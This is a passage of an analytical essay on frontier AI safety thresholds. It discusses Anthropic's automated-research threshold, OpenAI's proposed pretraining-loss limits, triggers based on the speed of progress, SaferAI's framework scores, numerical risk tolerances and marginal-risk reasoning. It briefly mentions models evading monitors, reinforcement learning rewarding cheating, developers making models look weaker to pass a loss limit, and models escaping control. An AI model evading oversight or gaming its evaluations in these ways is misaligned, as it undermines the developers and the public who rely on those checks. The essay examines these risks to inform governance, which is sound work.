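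A serious restriction on automated AI research would hurt Anthropic far more. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of the company's business plan is using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The people who decide whether the threshold has been crossed therefore work for a company that could suffer badly from a strict response. Even if they are honest, a small preference for the convenient answer is enough to affect their decision when the evidence allows either one. METR did find that the public August report understated the acceleration overall.

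Some pressures instead encourage a company to declare that a threshold has been met. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, which may help explain why Anthropic's declaration appeared there first. Investors may also welcome news that a company's research is speeding up. Declaring the threshold met did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, since its policy no longer contains a general promise to pause. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

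A company can more easily admit that a model has crossed a red line when the required response is milder. The release of Mythos 5.2 shows how this can work for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and hacking and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can thus accept that a model is dangerous in the wrong hands and still sell it. This approach helps much less with AI research, where the most important user is Anthropic itself, because filters on customers' requests don't slow a company's own use of a model to build the next one.

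That leaves outside review as the main check on a company's judgment about its own research. METR's reviews were useful because it was willing to disagree in public, and it caught a miscounted survey answer and a misleadingly reassuring sentence. But METR did not publish its review of the February report until May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, or its view that the models of mid-July might have crossed the threshold until November. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving them the same kind of access as employees. Evaluators with permanent access could object before a release, but they could not publish the evidence if the company kept the right to redact it, as Anthropic did with METR.

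## Could one measured quantity serve as a shared limit for all developers?

Anthropic's decision about its AI research threshold relied on staff polls, a disputed exponent and evidence that METR could not publish. A limit based on a number that every developer measures the same way might avoid some of these problems. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In July, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* had suggested using the speed at which AI is improving.

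### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model reads enormous amounts of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Pretraining loss measures the result of only the first stage.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse its sign and average the results:

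loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Here are two invented models predicting the last three words of that sentence:

| Next token | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln *p* | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 20% | 1.61 | 30% | 1.20 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
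| chocolate | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Loss (average) | | 1.07 | | 0.80 |
| Perplexity | | 2.9 | | 2.2 |

Model B predicts better, so its loss is lower. Its perplexity of 2.2 means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI runs this test on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a 37% chance, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

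### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published these figures for the first time, although they show competitors how far OpenAI has progressed. He argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly because models get better at prediction. If so, loss tracks general intelligence however much of the development work AI is doing. Loss has also held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

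Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current ways of checking models to become less reliable as models improve.

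Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The closest Pachocki comes is a forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, where a model would typically give the correct token a 50% chance. He adds that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

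Loss is only weakly linked to harm. As the loss of OpenAI's models fell, they gained fluent conversation, then expert-level hacking, then the ability to solve open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities rather than the point at which a particular kind of attack becomes likely.

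The milestone is better connected to a danger, because a developer that can't monitor its models may not notice when one of them deceives it or sabotages its work. It has much less to do with the danger of a model helping someone grow a virus, since understanding the model perfectly would not stop a customer from misusing it. Someone would also have to decide whether a new monitoring tool was good enough, so the limit would still require some of the judgment that a number was supposed to remove.

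OpenAI has described the proposal as a starting point. Davidmanheim reports that several OpenAI staff quickly told critics they were not making a specific proposal. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Pachocki's essay and a later one by OpenAI's leaders do not provide for outside checks.

### A sudden acceleration in OpenAI's figures

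OpenAI published the losses of 13 models. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and placed the break between the lines in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

The difference matters for any limit near 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier pace but less than five months at the new one, which would leave developers little time to agree on the limit, let alone reach the milestone.

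But a few months of data cannot establish the new pace very firmly. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from four to ten times the earlier pace, depending on how METR fits the trend. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. OpenAI also concedes that its set of test code is small.

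The tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, is a possible source of error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 90 for each. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. The second model then looks far more advanced, even though it predicts the passage no better.

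The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens is a fairly easy fix. A shared limit would also require companies to test their models on the same text, because each currently uses its own code.

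Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If so, ordinary human work produced the improvements, and the curve is steep partly because OpenAI was catching up.

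Capability indexes do not show a matching break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggests this may be because models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem. A model can get better at long reasoning while its loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better reasoning to different degrees over time. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, much of the progress made in 2024 and 2025 did not show up in loss.

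### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a similar point on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most serious is that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates Kaplan's comparison of pretraining losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

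| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. The same effect is smaller in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

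Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the figure by changing how they organise training or the format of the test. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring results, which a model can sometimes get by cheating. A limit meant to make models easier to control could therefore encourage training that has the opposite effect.

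Kaplan proposes several measures instead of one, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which would help because each company now grades itself.

Of these measures, the ability to evade monitoring has the clearest connection to harm. If a model can hide what it is doing from the systems meant to catch it, its developer can no longer rely on them. To choose the cut-off, a developer could decide what proportion of deliberate sabotage its monitors must catch, and stop when they fall below that. Overall capability has the same weakness as loss, since no value on the index is defined as dangerous. The effect of AI on research is closer to what Kaplan wants to avoid, which is AI systems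 improving their successors without human oversight, but METR and Anthropic had so much trouble estimating it in October.

### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models would improve without crossing a limit on loss. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusted their losses for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date.

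Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. Among the best open-weight models, whatever their loss, it rose by 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the progress (6.9 ÷ 13.3) happened without improvement in loss, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Measuring loss on web pages instead of code hardly changed the result. This is some evidence against another of Ord's objections, that OpenAI's choice of code favors recent models because developers now train them on more code.

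If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for them. His models also come from a period without a limit, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably make faster progress elsewhere. Halving the speed would still be a large effect for such a simple rule.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing down AI, reached a similar verdict in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The analysis assesses a simple version in which, for at least the next few months, developers train no model with a lower loss than today's. It concludes that this "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

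They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They also expect developers to keep discovering better training methods that the limit bars them from using. If the limit were later lifted, or if a company broke it, those methods could produce a very fast jump in capability. Rivals could also steal the methods while the limit is in place. Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is still useful unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good, and that governments or companies could lift the limit gradually.

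Their example of how to cheat is a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A less extreme version shows how little cheating a company would need. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a one-in-a-billion chance to a symbol that makes up 1% of the test. Each appearance of the symbol now contributes 20.7 to the total, and the measured loss rises to:

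0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7 = 0.90

That is about the same loss as GPT-4. A limit on loss gives developers a reason to make their models look weaker in this way. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to inspect the training data and algorithms, and perhaps to train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities return. They still consider a concrete number harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

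Pachocki's missing cut-off worries them less because they already want a slowdown. They consider alignment, security and society's preparations inadequate now, so they would accept the current level as the limit. This ties the limit to harm through an overall judgment that present risks are too high. A developer that disagrees with that judgment would find no reason in the loss figures to stop at 0.76 instead of 0.70.

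Stein-Perlman, the critic of xAI's honesty limit, objects more strongly in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He argues that limiting AI research itself is more important than limiting the models it produces, and he would rather cap the computing power available for research. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a limit tied to a monitoring milestone would either last a long time or end on weak evidence.

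### A trigger based on the speed of progress

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from expected harm for hacking and biological weapons, but its trigger for automated AI research is a substantial rise in the rate of AI progress. The aim is a common minimum that outsiders can audit, though any company can still set a stricter threshold. The paper describes this trigger as compatible with the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use.

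The procedure is to quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a new model breaks it. Analyses that METR and Epoch AI did for other purposes show how much the result depends on the details.

Progress looks different on different measures:

| Measure | When progress sped up | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | About 7 times |
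| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark | No acceleration found | |

The figures for the index and the time horizon come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML may not have accelerated because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike in the tasks that recent training has emphasised. A company allowed to choose its own measure could pick one on which progress had not accelerated, so developers would have to agree on the measure in advance.

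Whether a model triggers safety measures can also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose an index rose by 8 points a year until early 2024 and has risen by 15 points a year since then, an acceleration of about the size Epoch AI found. A new model then gains 12 points in six months, a pace of 24 points a year. If the cut-off is double the baseline, the model triggers safety measures when compared with the older trend, which it exceeds threefold, but not when compared with the recent one, since its pace is 1.6 times that trend. If the baseline is regularly updated to include recent years, progress can accelerate repeatedly without ever reaching double the baseline.

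Analysts test for a break by comparing the new result with the baseline's prediction. In the example, the recent trend predicts a gain of 7.5 points in six months, so the model is 4.5 points above it. If models commonly land 4 points above or below the trend, the difference could be chance. Several more models would show whether the trend has changed, but waiting for them defeats some of the purpose of a trigger, especially if they arrive in quick succession. Claude Opus 4.7 returned to the earlier trend after Mythos Preview, which suggests that acting on one model risks a false alarm.

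A break can also occur because one company catches up with another. Commenting on METR's Anthropic report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist separates the index by company. He finds that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's and came with its reasoning models, while Anthropic's models show nothing similar until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once. He asks why Anthropic's acceleration should be attributed to AI helping with research rather than to the same change in training methods, made about a year later.

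None of the three steps would address his point, because they measure the speed of progress but not its cause. Anthropic's threshold does depend on whether automation plausibly accounts for much of a doubling, and its result stayed in dispute for months because of that condition. A trigger that ignores the cause would be quicker to apply. Hiring or a backlog of human research would sometimes set it off, but fast progress leaves less time to prepare, whatever its cause.

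Time also connects this trigger to harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that automated research could worsen other dangers, such as loss of control over AI systems and the concentration of power, but it does not trace a path to any particular catastrophe. The cut-off could be based on how long safeguards take to build. If a developer needs six months to build them, and its warning tests give a year's notice of a dangerous capability at the normal pace, doubling the pace would cut the notice to six months, leaving no margin. The cut-off should then be somewhat below double, to allow time to detect the change. The trigger would still miss a dangerous capability that arrived on schedule, so a developer using it would also need red lines for weapons and hacking.

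## Do safety frameworks say how much risk is acceptable?

A developer that adds safeguards at a virology score of 60% accepts whatever risk comes from an unguarded model that scores 59%. If it moved the threshold to 70%, it would accept more. Either figure might be sensible, but nobody can judge without knowing how likely a disaster is at each score and how likely a disaster the developer is willing to accept. Red lines omit the same information. A company that adds filters once a model gives novices "meaningful" help has decided to tolerate both the danger below that point and the danger that remains with the filters in place.

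Critics say companies decide how much risk to accept without disclosing it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that a developer implicitly sets its risk tolerance when it chooses its safeguards, in a form that most outsiders can't interpret. Outsiders can then check whether the company followed its own rule, but not whether the rule was strict enough. They also have no fixed baseline for noticing that a company has become less cautious.

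### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, the nonprofit behind that paper, turned its proposals into a marking scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) applied the scheme to the frameworks of twelve companies that had made the Seoul commitments or published similar policies. The scheme has 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

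A company scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. A company scores higher for firm promises than for phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51%. It would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks or nuclear operators, but that good ways of analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

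Every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance, and most scored below 10%. The best were Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%). Some companies did describe the harm they wanted to avoid, but none gave a probability to go with it:

| Company | Harm to avoid | Accepted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | None stated |
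| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | None stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", not defined further | None stated |

xAI set exact limits but didn't show that a model meeting them would be unlikely to contribute to 100 deaths. Its description of unacceptable harm also covered only misuse, so it didn't say what harm its honesty limit, which was about losing control of a model, was meant to prevent. Magic, the other company that relied heavily on benchmark scores, got 11% overall.

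Companies that relied on red lines tended to define them in vague words such as "meaningful" and "severe". Google DeepMind's red line became vaguer during the study. Its framework had described a model that substantially accelerates AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". The change may have loosened the red line or just simplified the wording. Without a stated risk tolerance, readers can't tell how much more risk, if any, the new wording allows. Stelling and colleagues contrast such unexplained changes with Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause, for which the company gave detailed reasons.

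The study covers only published frameworks, so a company with good internal practices and a thin document scores badly. It also rewards companies for having a process, whether or not the process is any good, so a company could score well with thresholds that are too high to catch anything. The scoring involves judgment, and the criteria come from SaferAI's own proposals, so a low score partly means that a company has not adopted SaferAI's preferred approach. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

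Some details are also inconsistent. The top mark for risk analysis is Meta's 30% in the text but OpenAI's 28% in the tables. Stelling and colleagues also write that no company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions. The finding on tolerances is more reliable because anyone can check the twelve documents for an accepted probability.

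The scores for at least three companies are now out of date. Anthropic was scored on its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026 and has revised several times since. xAI rewrote its framework in December 2025 and again in June 2026, and the June version leaves acceptable risk to an overall judgment. Google DeepMind has added a lower tier of capability levels, and OpenAI has promised a new approach.

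### What a 1-in-20 limit allows

xAI's former rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry shows how little an exact number can reveal about risk. Suppose a model answers 5% of such questions, and each attempt is independent of the others, like a roll of a 20-sided die. The chance that someone gets at least one answer in *n* tries is:

*P*(at least one answer) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

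| Number of tries | If the model answers 5% | If the model answers 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |

A model right at the limit would probably fail within 14 tries and almost certainly within 60, which a determined person could make in an afternoon.

Real attempts are not independent. A model might always refuse the same 19 questions and always answer the twentieth, so repeating a refused question achieves nothing. Another might refuse every plainly worded question but answer all 20 for anyone who finds a particular jailbreak. Both models could answer 5% of attempts on average. Monitoring also lowers the chance of getting an answer, from 95% to 40% if the company suspends an account after ten restricted questions, at least for people who can't open another account.

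The number of test questions affects how much confidence a pass deserves. To show with 95% confidence that a model answers less than 5% of the time, a tester needs it to refuse all of at least 59 questions, because a model with a 5% answer rate would refuse 59 in a row only 4.8% of the time. If the model answers one question, the tester needs 93 in total. Answering 4 questions out of 100 is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%, because a model with a true rate of 5% would do at least that well 44% of the time. Even a large test supports conclusions only about attempts similar to those the testers made.

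None of this shows how much harm to expect. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people a year each make 60 attempts. If 5% of attempts succeed, about 190 of those people get an answer. If one in a million of the people who get an answer goes on to cause a mass-casualty outbreak, the yearly probability of an outbreak is about 190 in a million. If one in 10,000 does, it is almost 2%. The model's test score is the same in both cases, but the second risk is a hundred times the first. A stricter limit may also help less than it seems to. Cutting the success rate from 5% to 1% reduces the number of people who get an answer from about 190 to about 90, so a fivefold improvement in the score only roughly halves the risk.

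### Working backwards from a tolerance

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend starting with a risk threshold, which limits how much risk of harm is acceptable. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler et al. consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds can inform decisions more directly.

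The virology example shows how this works. The ceiling there was a yearly probability of 20 in a million for an outbreak that kills more than 1,000 people. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously try to make a virus with the model's help, and that one success in 1,000 leads to such an outbreak. When the probabilities are small:

yearly risk ≈ attempts × chance of success × chance that a success causes an outbreak

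To stay under the ceiling, the chance of success can be at most:

0.00002 ÷ (20 × 0.001) = 0.001

The red line therefore belongs at a model that gives an attacker a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. That is much stricter than a phrase like "can bring a science graduate through the work" suggests. The result depends on its assumptions, and if the true number of attempts is 200 rather than 20, the red line is ten times too lax. But critics can argue that an estimate of 20 attempts is too low, while a term like "meaningful" gives them no specific estimate to dispute.

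Campos and colleagues extend this reasoning to safeguards. They pair a key risk indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, with a key control indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator has to reach a matching one. Any two of the tolerance, the risk level and the control level determine the third. With the same assumptions as before:

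share of attackers the safeguards must stop = 1 − (0.001 ÷ chance of success without safeguards)

| Attacker's chance of success with an unguarded model | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | None |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 99% |

A model that just meets the 1-in-20 limit, refusing 95% of restricted questions, stops only about 5% of attackers who each make 60 independent attempts.

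Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example. If a model scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, the developer must reach RAND's third security level to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million of damage below 1%. To find the right score, they suggest surveying experts over several rounds. The experts might, for instance, identify the hacking tasks a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Those tasks would form a benchmark whose scores correspond to real-world risk.

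This approach would keep benchmark thresholds but give them a justification. A developer that can't reach the required level of control would have to stop development until it can. The approach also calls for indicators of conditions outside the company, such as growing use of AI by criminals, because more attempts raise the risk even if the model stays the same. Nine of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 10% or less on tracking such changes. Campos and colleagues concede that it remains difficult to link capabilities to amounts of risk with current methods.

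### Tolerances in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries already publish numerical limits on acceptable risk. In 1988 guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

British nuclear safety rules set two risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, a plant may run, but its operator has to keep looking for improvements and reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

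The middle band could be useful for AI. With a single limit, whether a company must act depends on which side of it an uncertain estimate falls on, as Anthropic found when it estimated the acceleration of its own research at just under a factor of two. With two limits, the company must still do something if the estimate falls between them.

Both industries also specify what the number applies to, a flight-hour in one and a plant-year in the other. The equivalent for AI could be a model, a company or the whole industry. If each of twelve developers may run a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, together they may run about 1 in 830. Risks also add up within a company. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies usually judge each type of risk separately and have no stated method for adding them up, so four acceptable risks may produce an unacceptable total. Campos and colleagues suggest treating the tolerance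 as a budget. A company that wants to build a better coding model could accept a higher risk of cyberattacks, but would then have to accept less risk elsewhere.

### The case against numbers

AI developers lack the long failure records behind aviation's limits, and Ziosi and colleagues find that this shortage of data limits estimates of loss of control in particular. Companies would have to rely heavily on expert judgment, and researchers know little about how well it works in this field. Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the probability of accidents that have rarely or never happened, and they do so by working through the chains of smaller failures that could cause them. But they know the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, while AI developers also have to account for attackers who look for ways around a safety system.

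The main reply is that companies must still decide whether to release a model when data is lacking, and a company that releases one has judged the risk acceptable on whatever evidence it has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, makes this argument in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It invites companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to quantify that belief so that others can criticise it, and it expects the numbers to look poorly justified. If they do, that would be a reason for caution about the releases as well as the numbers.

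Companies can also treat weak evidence as a reason to ignore a risk. Cohere left the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously out of its safety framework, partly because it thought the studies of how likely this is were immature. A company may reasonably set priorities, but if it leaves out a risk because nobody can measure it, it accepts an unknown amount of that risk.

False precision is a more serious problem. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical estimate can hide uncertainty, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. Suppose analysts put the yearly probability of an outbreak somewhere between 2 and 2,000 in a million. A report that gives only a middle value of 63 will look far more informative than it is. The ceiling of 20 falls within that range, so the ceiling alone can't settle whether to release the model.

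A numerical tolerance therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. The company could promise to act on the top of the range, or build in a safety margin, for example by releasing a model only if the central estimate is below 5 when the ceiling is 20. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out. Estimating early also helps. Campos and colleagues want most of the estimating finished before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. A company could still choose its assumptions to get the answer it wants, but if it publishes them, outsiders can object.

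A number of deaths or dollars can represent the harm from an epidemic or a cyberattack, but Ziosi and colleagues doubt that a clear estimate can capture discrimination or human rights violations. That is a good reason to set numerical tolerances only for harms that people can count.

The remaining objection is that there is no agreement on who should choose the number. Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as what society will accept, and think regulators should set it through a democratic process. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate choice. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds and to warn when models approach them. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their products' safety. They do not consider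 an industry body independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all its funding.

This is persuasive, since most of the people exposed to the risk don't work for the companies or own shares in them. But governments may choose different limits, or none, and until they act, the companies' unstated tolerances remain in force. Campos and colleagues therefore want companies to publish their own figures in the meantime, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. SaferAI found almost no sign of this. Every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance about its tolerance except Google DeepMind, which scored 10%.

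Whoever chooses the number also has to decide how much weight to give a model's benefits. People might accept more risk from a model that helps cure diseases than from one that writes advertisements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends that risk managers take benefits into account once they understand the potential harms. That order makes it harder for a model's appeal to influence the estimate of its dangers.

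### When competitors set the tolerance

Limits on marginal risk are a kind of risk tolerance, because they allow a company to add a small amount to the existing risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models. The total risk that such a company accepts depends on what its competitors have released, so it can rise without any change to the company's policy.

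Anthropic's exception broadened over time. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a narrower exception in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that a competitor has released a model with such capabilities and without equivalent protections, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor.

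The argument for these exceptions is that strict safeguards on one model can be expensive yet achieve little if an equally dangerous model is available without them. The Frontier Model Forum uses similar reasoning to decide which risks frameworks should cover, and considers frameworks most valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely know whether the argument applies. It would have to measure a competitor's model and verify that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, but many safeguards are confidential. Anthropic could not even determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold.

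Even with perfect information, lower safeguards leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the other dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because two models can have complementary strengths. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If one chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second one that does the same exposes more people to it. And if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

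Meta's version shows how a relative threshold can stop working. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker could use either one. The attack would not depend on a particular model, so neither model would cross the threshold, even though the attack was impossible a week earlier.

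A fixed baseline, such as a world without modern AI (for example, the technology of 2023), avoids this problem. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify whether they use one or compare a model with the most dangerous models already available.

A dispute on the forum LessWrong shows how large the gap between marginal and total risk can be. The post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the concept of marginal risk for justifying unacceptable risk-taking. One argument in the discussion is that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply gives a counterexample in which three developers each independently have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability that at least one does so is 99.2%, and it falls only to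 96% if one developer stops. Each developer could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of about 3 percentage points while a catastrophe was almost certain.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after jobs at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold all five liable.

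A company could still use marginal risk to decide where its safeguards will do the most good, as long as a fixed ceiling limits total risk. The ceiling is harder to apply once existing models have exceeded it, as they had in the virology example. The company could refuse to add to the risk, but only the other companies, or a government with authority over all of them, could bring the total back below the ceiling.

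## Can test results be converted into expected harm?

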